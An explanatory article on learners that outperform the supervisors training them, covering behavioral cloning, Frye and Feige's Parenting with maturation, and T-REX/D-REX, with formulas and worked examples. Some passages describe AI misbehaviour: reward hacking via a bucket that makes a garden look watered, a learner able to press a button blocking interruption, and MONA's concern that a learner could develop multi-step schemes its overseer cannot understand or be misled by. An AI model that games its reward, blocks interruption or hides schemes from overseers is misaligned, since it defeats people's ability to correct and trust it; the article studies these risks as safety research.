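# Whether a Learner Can Outperform the Supervisor That Trained It, and How to Test the Claim

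## What counts as outperforming a supervisor

In machine learning, a supervisor is the person or model whose demonstrations, judgments or labels train another system, the learner. Examples include a chess player whose recorded games train a chess program, a contractor who watches pairs of video clips and picks the better one, and a small language model whose answers train a larger model. Researchers have reported learners that did the task better than their supervisors. A learner that copies its supervisor perfectly gets exactly its supervisor's score, so any gain has to come from something other than copying.

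The idea that a machine could surpass its teacher is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing (1950), answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He noted that a pupil taught only this way cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil. Arthur Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program scored a board position by adding up weighted features, and it adjusted the weights to bring that score closer to the one it computed after looking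 several moves ahead. In self-play, one version (Alpha) changed its weights during the game while another (Beta) kept its weights fixed, and Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. Samuel chose not to give the program expert knowledge of how to play, but he did fix the sign of one term, the advantage in pieces, because that term defined the task, and with the sign reversed the program would have learned to get better at give-away checkers instead.

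### The copying argument

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is the score for one step, and the return is the total reward over an episode. In the Atari game Pong, a player gets a reward of plus one for each rally won and minus one for each rally lost, so the return is the final margin. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from a given situation if the player follows that policy from then on. Samuel's score for a board position was an early, rough measure similar to a value function. Ground truth means the correct answers or true scores, whether or not the supervisor knows them.

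Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R^*(s_t)\right],$$

where $R^*(s_t)$ is the true reward in the situation at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a given task, the right-hand side depends only on the policy. If the learner's policy matches the supervisor's in every situation, their expected returns are therefore equal. More data does not change this, since it only brings the copy closer to the original.

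In practice, copies are inexact and can perform better or worse than the original. The standard method, behavioral cloning, trains a neural network to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible in the situations where they were taken. Brown and colleagues cloned mediocre demonstrators on two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The clone's average return was below the demonstrator's on six of the nine tasks and above it on three. The two were often close, with the clone scoring 83.4 against the demonstrator's 85.5 on the racing game Enduro and 530 against 524 on Seaquest. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the clone scored far lower, at −115.9 against 187.7. On Q\*bert it averaged about 1,014 against 770, but with a standard deviation of 721, so this is weak evidence that the clone played better. Brown and colleagues conclude that cloning usually matches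 the demonstrator's average performance, and at best slightly exceeds it when the demonstrator's mistakes are scattered roughly at random.

### Demonstrating, judging and labelling

The copying argument is strongest against a supervisor who supplies actions, which is only one of the jobs a supervisor can do. A supervisor who demonstrates performs the task while the learner records it. A supervisor who labels gives their own answer to a question, such as whether an email is spam. A label is in effect a one-step demonstration, so the copying argument covers it too, because a learner that reproduces every answer its supervisor would give is right exactly as often as the supervisor. A supervisor who judges evaluates behaviour that someone else produced, commonly through a preference judgment, which states which of two behaviours or answers is better. Because a judgment contains no action to copy,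 the learner has to find its behaviour by some other means, usually trial and error, and the supervisor chooses among the attempts.

A person can be poor at demonstrating a task but good at judging attempts at it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. In the experiments, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network fitted a reward function to these choices, a policy was trained to maximise the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplied more clips to compare. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The person giving the feedback did not need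 to be able to do a backflip, or to produce one by setting the forces on the robot's joints. Some measured gaps between judging and acting are wide. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the simulated supervisor waters only about two plants per episode when it acts, but its judgments train a learner that comes close to the five or more watered by a conventionally trained agent.

A supervisor's demonstrations can also be worse than the supervisor's own performance. Brown and colleagues point out that some people are good at a task but struggle to demonstrate it by moving a robot's arm by hand or steering the robot remotely. A learner that outperforms those demonstrations may still be worse than the person at the task, and the only way to find out is to measure the person doing it in the ordinary way.

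### Where a gain has to come from

For yes/no questions, simple accounting shows what a better-than-supervisor learner must do. On every question where learner and supervisor agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these questions add nothing to the difference between their scores. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Hence

$$\text{learner's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy} = P(\text{disagree, supervisor wrong}) - P(\text{disagree, supervisor right}).$$

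Suppose a supervisor answers 80% of questions correctly and a learner disagrees with it on 12% of them. If the learner is right on 9 of those 12 percentage points and the supervisor is right on the other 3, the learner scores 80 + 9 − 3 = 86%. The learner still shares 11 points of error with the supervisor and adds 3 of its own.

The identity limits how much a learner can gain. A perfect copy of the supervisor gains nothing, and a learner that disagrees on 2% of questions can gain at most two points, whatever the mechanism. Disagreeing at random usually lowers accuracy. If the learner in the example had disagreed with its supervisor on a random 12% of questions, it would have lost 9.6 points on questions the supervisor got right and gained 2.4 on questions it got wrong, finishing at 72.8%. It gained because three quarters of its disagreements fell on the supervisor's errors, which make up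 only a fifth of all questions. The more accurate the supervisor, the more selective a learner's disagreements have to be to outperform it.

Two learners can also improve on the supervisor by the same amount but differ in how often they get wrong what it got right. A learner that disagrees with the supervisor on 30% of questions, correcting its errors on 18% and replacing its correct answers with wrong ones on 12%, also scores 86%. Someone deciding whether to replace the supervisor might well prefer the first learner, which replaces correct answers with wrong ones on only 3% of questions.

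With more than two possible answers, the learner and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. Those cases don't affect the gain, which is the share of questions that only the learner gets right minus the share that only the supervisor gets right. Whether there are two possible answers or more, we can count the disagreements without ground truth, but we need ground truth to sort them into corrections and new mistakes.

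### Better than which supervisor

Samuel's program beat Samuel, and for years people took this to mean that it could beat strong players. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the foremost players in the United States. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey's tournament record never justified that description, and Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight. These losses do not contradict the original claim, which was only that the program outperformed Samuel.

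A single demonstrator provides two natural reference points. Brown and colleagues count a policy as going beyond the demonstrator if its expected return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and as going beyond the best demonstration if it exceeds the highest return among them. In their Pong results, the clone met only the first standard, averaging 8.6 against the demonstrator's average of 3.7 and best game of 14.0. The average is the better measure of the demonstrator's skill. The best demonstration is a stricter standard, but it depends partly on luck and partly on the number of attempts, since a demonstrator who plays a hundred games will tend to have a better best game than an equally skilled one who plays ten. On HalfCheetah there was only one demonstration, so the average and the best were the same.

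When a learner has several supervisors, it can also be compared with the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on the recorded games of many chess players, uses its title word only for a learner whose average reward exceeds that of every expert behind its data. The paper proves that an exact copy of the experts' pooled answers cannot meet this standard. If each answer comes from an expert picked at random, the pool's expected reward is the mean of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. For example, if three experts score 60, 70 and 80, the copy scores 70. It outperforms the weakest expert by ten points merely by copying, but scores ten points below the best.

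The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may change without this assumption. For example, if a cardiologist answered all the heart questions in a training set and a dermatologist answered all the skin questions, an exact copy of their answers would beat either doctor on the whole set. The copying argument would still hold, since the copy only equals the two doctors working together, but the copy would also outperform each supervisor individually.

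The remaining reference point is a learner of the same kind trained on ground truth, which shows how much of the possible improvement the supervisor's labels produced. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that beating one's own training labels, beating the best single supervisor and matching the ground-truth-trained learner are three achievements, none of which implies another. In the simplest case they treat, the student (a learner trained on another model's labels) can express only certain patterns, and it fits the labels as closely as those patterns allow. It therefore inherits the part of the label error that it can express and filters out the rest. Training on ground truth can also leave the student with some error, because the correct answers may not fit those patterns. The student's final error is the sum of this error and the error it inherits from the labels.

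Suppose the labels have a mean squared error of 5. The student filters out 4 and inherits 1, and the remainder of its error, which it would have even if trained on ground truth, is 2. Its total error is 3, which is lower than that of its labels but higher than that of the ground-truth-trained learner (2) or a second supervisor with an error of 2.5. Now suppose the labels have an error of 1, and the student filters out all of it. Its error is 2, which matches the ground-truth-trained learner but is worse than its supervisor's. Matching ground-truth training therefore doesn't prove that a student outperforms its supervisor, because the student may be the weaker model.

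### Five sources of improvement

The disagreement identity implies that a learner can outperform its supervisor only if some mechanism makes it disagree with the supervisor more often where the supervisor is wrong than where the supervisor is right. Researchers have identified at least five such mechanisms.

- **Better judgment than action.** A supervisor who recognises good behaviour without being able to produce it can steer a learner's trial and error to a level the supervisor never reaches.
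- **An inferred goal.** A learner can work out from flawed demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to do, and then pursue that goal more competently.
- **Averaged errors.** When mistakes are scattered, across many supervisors or across one supervisor's many attempts, the most common answer can be right more often than the answers it came from.
- **The student's prior knowledge.** In weak-to-strong generalization, a more capable student outperforms the weaker model whose labels trained it, in part because it does not take over every error in those labels.
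- **Outcomes from the world.** A won game or a program that runs correctly gives the learner information that no supervisor had to possess, which is how Samuel's program could pass its author.

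## Maturation: learning from a parent that judges better than it acts

Parenting, the algorithm behind the plant-watering learner, trains a learner on a supervisor's judgments of its behaviour. Frye and Feige, researchers at the London company Faculty, named it for its loose resemblance to raising a child, and they call the supervisor the parent. They designed it mainly for safety, in tasks where people already understand which behaviour is good and which is dangerous. A learner that explores by trial and error will try dangerous actions too, so Frye and Feige had theirs do whatever the parent's judgments favoured. This made it safer but short-sighted. They added maturation, the step that lets the learner outperform the parent, to correct the short-sightedness.

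### From judgments to a policy

The learner receives the parent's judgments in two ways. The first is guidance, which the learner requests before acting in an unfamiliar place. Frye and Feige tested the algorithm in gridworlds, small maps of square cells that DeepMind researchers had designed to bring out particular safety problems. In these tests, the learner looks at the four cells around it and counts how often it has asked for guidance in the same surroundings. If the count is $f$, it asks with probability $p^f$, where $p$ is a setting between 0 and 1. In new surroundings $f$ is zero, so it always asks. With $p = 0.5$, it asks half the time after one earlier request and a quarter of the time after two. When it asks, it proposes two different actions, and the parent picks one, accepts either, or rejects both. If the parent rejects both, the learner proposes two more.

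Guidance greatly reduced falls in a gridworld where the learner could fall into water. Frye and Feige trained learners from scratch 1,000 times with each of four methods and counted the falls before each learner found the best route. Conventional reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, averaged about 2,300 falls. Learning from the parent's preferences without guidance averaged 47. Adding guidance cut this to 15 with $p = 0.5$ and to 0.6 with $p = 0.99$, which took about 49 requests per run.

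The second way is the preference judgment. In familiar surroundings, the learner acts without asking and occasionally records a clip. Some clips begin with the action it currently rates highest, others with an alternative. The parent later compares one clip of each kind. Both must start in the same situation but with different actions, so the parent's choice is evidence about which first action is better there.

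The learner then adjusts its policy to agree with these choices, a step that Frye and Feige call direct policy learning. For clips 0 and 1, starting in situation $s_0$ with actions $a_0^{(0)}$ and $a_0^{(1)}$, the loss to be minimised is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\;\sum_{i=0,1} \mu^{(i)} \log \frac{\pi(a_0^{(i)}\mid s_0)}{\pi(a_0^{(0)}\mid s_0)+\pi(a_0^{(1)}\mid s_0)},$$

where $\mu^{(i)}$ is 1 for the clip the parent preferred and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.2 to the preferred action and 0.3 to its rival. The preferred action has 0.4 of their combined probability, and the loss is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, the share rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Guidance enters the same formula as a pair of one-step clips. The learner never fits a reward function to the parent's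 choices, as the backflipping robot's training did, so it has no score of its own to chase by trial and error.

### Growing the clips

If each clip shows only a single step, the learner picks up the parent's opinion of each action taken alone, so it will pass over a good action whose benefit the parent fails to foresee. Maturation relies on the parent being able to recognise the benefit once a clip shows it, even if the parent would never have thought of the action.

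Training starts with one-step clips and continues until the policy, $\pi_1$, stops changing. The learner then copies $\pi_1$ into a new policy, $\pi_2$, and trains it on two-step clips. In each of these clips, $\pi_2$ proposes the first action, and the second is always the one $\pi_1$ rates highest. The parent's preference changes only how $\pi_2$ chooses the first action. Three-step clips use $\pi_3$, then $\pi_2$, then $\pi_1$. The same pattern continues up to length $T$, so the learner uses $\pi_k$ whenever $k$ steps remain in a clip.

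Frye and Feige explain this rule with a chess example in which the parent can see only one move ahead and the learner is now training on two-move clips. If $\pi_2$ chose both moves, its second might prepare a checkmate two moves later. The clip would end before the mate, so the parent would see a pointless move, and the clip might lose the comparison despite its good first move. $\pi_1$ has learned to choose final moves that look good to this parent, so when $\pi_1$ finishes the clip, the parent's verdict reflects the first move.

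### Why this is value iteration

The proof needs an assumption about how the parent compares clips. Frye and Feige assume that it adds up the rewards in the clip and then adds what it would expect to earn if it took over at the end. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a clip that earns $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$ and ends in situation $s_T$ scores

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} + \gamma^{T} V_{\text{parent}}(s_T),$$

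where $V_{\text{parent}}$ is the value function of the parent's own policy. The learner sees none of these numbers, only which clip won.

For one-step clips, the score is the reward plus the discounted parent's value of the next situation, $s'$. After enough comparisons $\pi_1$ takes the action with the highest score, and that score is

$$V_1(s) = \max_a\,[\,r + \gamma V_{\text{parent}}(s')\,].$$

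In a two-step clip, $\pi_1$ takes the second action, so everything from the second step onward, including the parent's estimate at the end, adds up to $V_1(s')$. The parent is therefore comparing first actions by $r + \gamma V_1(s')$, although it has never heard of $V_1$. The same argument carries each clip length to the next:

$$V_T(s) = \max_a\,[\,r + \gamma V_{T-1}(s')\,].$$

This is value iteration, a standard method for computing the best possible policy. It starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly replaces each one with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma$ below 1 the values converge to the optimum. In Parenting, the starting guess is the parent's own value function. The parent's usual action is always an option, so $V_1$ cannot be lower than $V_{\text{parent}}$,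 and by the same reasoning $V_2$ cannot be lower than $V_1$. A learner that follows $\pi_T$ throughout earns at least $V_T$. This guarantee never falls as the clips lengthen, though the learner's actual return may fall from one length to the next.

A small example without discounting shows what the second step adds. Action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 1 more, whatever one does there. Action R gives no reward and leads to a situation with two options, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 3. The parent habitually takes the option with a reward of 1.

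| First action | Pays at once | Parent's value of what follows | One-step score | Earned after it by $\pi_1$ | Two-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **3** |

The parent goes left and earns 2. On one-step clips it also prefers L, by 2 to 1, so the learner goes left too. The parent has also compared one-step clips of the two exits after R and preferred the one that earns 3, so $\pi_1$ has learned to take that exit, but this skill is useless while the learner keeps choosing L. In the two-step clips, R followed by $\pi_1$'s exit earns 3 and L earns 2, so the parent prefers the R clip and $\pi_2$ goes right. If the second step had followed the parent's own habit instead, the R clip would have earned 1 and the learner would have stayed with L.

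The example depends on the parent taking the exit worth 1 while preferring a clip of the exit worth 3. This mismatch follows from the proof's assumptions. If a parent knew its own values exactly and always took the action it scored highest, $V_1$ would equal $V_{\text{parent}}$, value iteration would change nothing, and the parent would already be playing optimally. A suboptimal parent with exact values must therefore act against its own one-step judgment in at least one situation. Frye and Feige's proof assumes exact judgment, which makes this gap certain, and shows how to exploit it. It therefore does not show that imperfect supervisors generally judge better than they act.

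The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and that each policy has settled wherever it matters before the clips grow.

### The plant-watering experiment

Frye and Feige tested maturation in a gridworld with 13 plants. The learner waters a dry plant by stepping onto it, and each watered plant has a 5% chance of drying out again at every step. Stepping into a bucket in the corner makes the whole garden look watered, so a learner rewarded for the number of green cells it sees would go there. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The parent never prefers a clip in which the learner enters the bucket, so Parenting gives the learner no reason to go there.

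Episodes lasted 10 steps, and the discount factor was 0.9. The parent walked clockwise around the edge of the garden. The learner received 1,000 queries at each clip length from 1 to 4, and Frye and Feige measured its average performance over 1,000 episodes at each stage. They ran the whole experiment three times to estimate the spread. For comparison, they removed the bucket and trained a conventional reinforcement learner on the true reward until it stopped improving. This learner achieved five or more waterings per episode. By the end of maturation, the parented learner came close to that level, while its parent achieved two.

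The result is what the proof predicts, and the experiment was designed to meet most of the proof's conditions. One exception was chance, which the proof leaves out but which entered the experiment through the drying plants. The parent was a program rather than a person, and it computed the value of every clip exactly. Frye and Feige say that future tests should drop this assumption of perfect feedback. The experiment therefore shows that a neural network can carry out the procedure with a few thousand judgments, but not whether anyone could supply judgments of that quality.

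The parent was also easy to beat. Walking clockwise makes sense for a gardener who tends the plants indefinitely, since each one has time to dry out before the next visit, but it wastes much of a 10-step episode. Frye and Feige chose this unsuitable route to see whether the learner would abandon it. Doubling this parent's score is therefore weak evidence of how much a learner could gain over a supervisor who was trying to do well.

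Two features of the design make it hard to tell how much the longer clips contributed. First, the learner that had reached four-step clips had received 4,000 judgments, compared with 1,000 for the learner on one-step clips, so part of any rise between them could come from extra training. Giving a learner all 4,000 judgments on one-step clips would have separated the two effects. Second, the learner had apparently already learned to navigate mazes by conventional reinforcement learning, as in most of Frye and Feige's experiments.

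This was the only environment used to test maturation. The other gridworld tests used one-step clips and examined either safety or whether parented behaviour carried over to new maps. In one, the learner could press a button to stop anyone from interrupting it. After 50 queries, it pressed the button in none of 100 trials.

### What a parent's misjudgments cost

A real parent will sometimes misjudge where a clip has left the learner. Suppose it reads everything inside the clip correctly, but its estimate of the final situation's value is off by up to $d$, measured against what an ideal player could earn from there. Let $G(p)$ be the true worth of a $T$-step plan $p$, meaning its discounted rewards plus $\gamma^T$ times the true value of its end. The parent's score, $\hat G(p)$, is then off by at most $\gamma^T d$. If $\hat p$ is the plan the parent scores highest and $p^*$ is the best plan,

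$$G(\hat p) \;\ge\; \hat G(\hat p) - \gamma^T d \;\ge\; \hat G(p^*) - \gamma^T d \;\ge\; G(p^*) - 2\gamma^T d.$$

The chosen plan loses at most $2\gamma^T d$. The full loss occurs only if the parent overrates the end of a worse plan by $d$ and underrates the end of the best plan by $d$. If the parent overrates every end by the same amount, the learner loses nothing, because the error cancels in the comparison. If the parent only underrates, the limit halves to $\gamma^T d$. The choice of L in the example came from underrating. The parent valued the situation after R at 1 when it was worth 3, an error of 2, so the one-step learner lost 1. Two-step clips ran to the end of the game, so the parent had no later situation to misjudge.

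With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is $1.8d$ for one-step clips and $1.3d$ for four-step clips, and it falls below $0.2d$ only when clips reach 22 steps. Discounting alone therefore does little to lower the limit at the clip lengths Frye and Feige used. Short clips help most when a few steps are enough to reveal the payoff.

These limits cover a single plan followed by ideal play, but a learner keeps choosing by the same flawed judgments, so its losses add up. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, analysed learners that plan $k$ steps ahead and use an imperfect estimate of what follows, which has the same form as the parent's score. Their limit on the total loss is on the order of $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$ times the error in the estimate. At a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplier is 9 for one-step plans and 1.9 for four-step plans. They also constructed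 a case in which one-step planning loses that much, so its weakness isn't due to a loose proof. Their result assumes that a single policy gives the best $k$-step plan from every situation. A learner that follows $\pi_T$ chooses afresh after every step, and its standard guarantee is weaker, at $2\gamma^T d/(1-\gamma)$. At the same discount factor, this falls only from $18d$ to $13d$ as $T$ rises from one to four.

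Sun and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, where the parent's estimate of what follows is perfect. Looking one step ahead is then enough to play optimally. Longer clips help only to the extent that the parent misjudges the value of the states where shorter ones end.

Sun and colleagues' learners received the true cost of each step, but a parent has to work out from the clip what happened, and longer clips contain more to get wrong. Suppose the parent misreads the reward at each step by up to $e$. The limit on the plan's loss becomes

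$$2\left[\gamma^T d + \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,e\right].$$

| Clip length $T$ | Multiplier on end-value error $d$ | Multiplier on per-step misreading $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 17.6 |

Lengthening the clips lowers the total only if $d$ is greater than $e/(1-\gamma)$. With the table's discount factor of 0.9, the parent's error about the future must be more than ten times its error about a single step it has just watched. That may often be true, since watching is easier than forecasting, but $e$ probably grows as clips get longer and attention slips. If $d$ is 10 and $e$ is a tenth of the clip length, the limit falls from 18.2 at one step to 15.9 at four, then rises to 20.0 at ten, so this parent should stop maturing its learner after about four steps.

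Maturation also passes on mistakes. Suppose the parent had misjudged the two exits after R and preferred the one with a reward of 1. Then $\pi_1$ would have learned to take that exit, and every two-step clip of R would have had a reward of 1. The learner would have kept choosing L even if the parent had judged all the two-step clips perfectly.

*MONA* (2025) proposes keeping the learner short-sighted on purpose. Each action is rewarded for its immediate result plus the overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. Training never rewards an action for what actually follows several steps later, so the learner has no incentive to develop a multi-step scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. One-step Parenting works in much the same way. Maturation produces its gains by letting demonstrated results override the parent's forecast, which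 gradually gives up this protection. The trade is worthwhile only if the parent can still tell a real benefit from an apparent one in a long clip, and some judges can be misled.

### Whether people judge like the programmed parent

Frye and Feige's parent considers both what happens in a clip and where the clip leaves the learner, and people seem to do something similar. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 of them. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (rank correlation of 0.3 or higher). A model that scored clips by rewards plus the change in position predicted the choices slightly better than one that used rewards alone. The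 geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to people's actual choices was about 0.57, against 0.54 for rewards alone and 0.50 for a coin toss.

The fuller model also valued positions by what an ideal driver would earn from them, whereas the parent in the proof values them by what it would earn itself. Knox and colleagues did not test the parent's method. The difference matters for maturation because one-step clips would be enough if people really judged by ideal values.

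People can learn to score clips in a prescribed way, at least for a while. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught a group of 10 people to add up a clip's rewards and the change in position. Their preferences fitted that rule significantly better than those of 10 untrained people. The benefit disappeared in a follow-up experiment, where people learned the rule in the delivery game and were then tested in a new spaceship game. A simpler rule, counting only the rewards inside the clip, did carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that applying a taught rule in a new setting may have been too tiring.

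People can also be wrong about how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer a clip that ends at the left edge, which is actually a dead end. The paper shows that a learner can separate what such a person wants from what the person believes if it fits a reward function and the person's value estimates together. Parenting has no such step, so the false belief carries over into the policy. Longer clips can correct it. Once they are long enough for the robot to reach the treasure, one clip ends at the treasure and the other at a wall, and the parent no longer has to imagine what happens next.

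Even with longer clips, chance can lead a judge to prefer the worse policy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, compare a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, with a policy that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a perfectly accurate judge who sees one clip of each will prefer the second 90% of the time, so direct policy learning would settle on the second. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, have the judge compare batches of clips by their average quality instead. In Xu and colleagues' example, batches of seven are enough for the judge to prefer the better policy more often than not, because 52% of such batches from that policy contain at least one win, though the judge must watch fourteen clips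 for each comparison.

The closest thing to maturation with unreliable judges is Xu and colleagues' own algorithm. Like maturation, it works backwards, training the last action first and then using the trained later actions to finish each clip. Its clips always run to the end of the episode, so the judge never has to estimate what comes after. To keep the total loss below a target over $H$ steps, it allows each step only about $1/H$ of that loss, so the number of comparisons in its guarantee grows with the square of $H$. They tested it with simulated judges on a 4-by-4 grid, 32 times per setting. When the judge was almost always right, the algorithm nearly always found the best policy. In a noisier setting, where the judge preferred even the best possible route over a worthless one only 66% of the time, the results varied widely. These judges had no policy of their own, so the experiment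 did not test whether the learner outperformed its supervisor.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Parenting itself with human parents, or with simulated parents that make mistakes. The next steps listed in Faculty's *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019) were to test the algorithm in more complex environments and to check whether it uses human input efficiently enough to be practical.

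## Inferring the goal behind imperfect demonstrations

Maturation depends on a parent who can keep judging clips as they get longer, but a learner that infers its supervisor's goal and represents it as a reward function can keep practising on its own. The supervisor's skill then matters less than how accurately the learner has inferred the goal.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The backflipping robot learned in this way, with a neural network predicting the reward. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, the model that Christiano and colleagues used gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 as

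$$\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

If two clips have totals of 3 and 2, for example, the probability that the person chooses the first is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The backflip took 900 comparisons, and training a two-legged simulated robot to run on one leg took 800. Neither movement has an official score, so the evidence of success is video.

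On eight robot tasks with a score, a learner trained on 700 comparisons per task came close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, a learner exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score alone. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained on their comparisons did better than the same kind of learner trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the learner trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues did not measure how well the people giving feedback could play, so these scores indicate how much information comparisons carry but cannot be used to calculate how much a learner outperformed its supervisor.

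The learned reward was reliable only for the kinds of behaviour people had compared. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. This limitation is a problem for any learner meant to outperform a demonstrator, since it has to behave in ways the demonstrator never did.

### Explaining a ranking

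Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually by searching for one under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the search succeeds, the best behavior under that reward is roughly what the demonstrator did, including the mistakes.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, proposed looking for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their algorithm, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For every pair in which demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$, it uses the same probability formula as Christiano and colleagues, and it minimises

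$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \prec j} \log \frac{e^{\hat R(j)}}{e^{\hat R(i)}+e^{\hat R(j)}}.$$

If the network assigns the better demonstration a total of 3 and the worse one 2, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals are swapped, it adds 1.31. A conventional reinforcement learner then maximises the fitted reward, with no further help from the supervisor.

For each Atari game, T-REX had 12 demonstrations, which a person could rank with at most 66 comparisons. To get enough training data, Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into thousands of pairs of short snippets, with each snippet labelled by the rank of the demonstration it came from. They also blanked out the on-screen score and remaining lives so that the network could not use them.

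T-REX extrapolated well beyond its demonstrations on the one-legged robot Hopper. The best run in the worst set of demonstrations covered a distance of 3.7, while T-REX's learner covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 of a learner trained on the true reward. A reward that rises with forward progress would explain why runs that went farther ranked higher, and it would keep rising at speeds no demonstration had reached. The method failed on the four-legged robot Ant, where the fitted reward tracked the true one less closely. The demonstrations reached 54.6, but the learner reached only 7.3.

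In most of these experiments, the ranking came from the true scores, so it contained no mistakes. Brown and colleagues also had crowd workers compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices matched the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of eight games. It scored almost nothing on Enduro, where the choices were least accurate, but succeeded on Beam Rider, where 63% of them matched the true scores.

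### Making a ranking from noise

A supervisor may have no ranking to give, or only demonstrations of similar quality. In their paper on D-REX, Brown and colleagues generate the ranking automatically:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a fraction $\epsilon$ of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank each run by its noise level, with noisier runs counting as worse.
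4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy to maximise that reward.

Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$, and there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost never the best. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of its actions are random, the expected share of poor actions is $1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the clone makes 40% poor choices without noise, 70% when half its actions are random and 100% when all of them are. The fitted reward assigns high value to anything that becomes rarer as noise increases and treats anything equally common at every noise level as irrelevant. The new policy then follows the trend of improvement from random play to the clone's level and beyond.

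D-REX needs a demonstrator who is clearly better than random, but no judgments from a person. In the Atari version, Brown and colleagues did provide one hint by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. Without this, the learner sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small predicted rewards.

### When the learner is sure to win

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner with an inferred reward must outperform its demonstrator. Let the inferred reward be a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of the situation such as speed or the number of bricks left, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner's expected return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations if

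$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible policy. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the inferred reward across all situations. The feature-count error, $\epsilon_\Phi$, is the largest difference, across features, between a feature's discounted total under the best policy and its discounted total under the learner's policy.

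The right-hand side is an upper limit on how far the learner can fall short of the best path. Since the weights sum to at most 1, differences in feature totals add at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ to this shortfall. An error of $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ at every step adds up to at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, and it counts twice because the inferred reward may be too high on the learner's path and too low on the best one.

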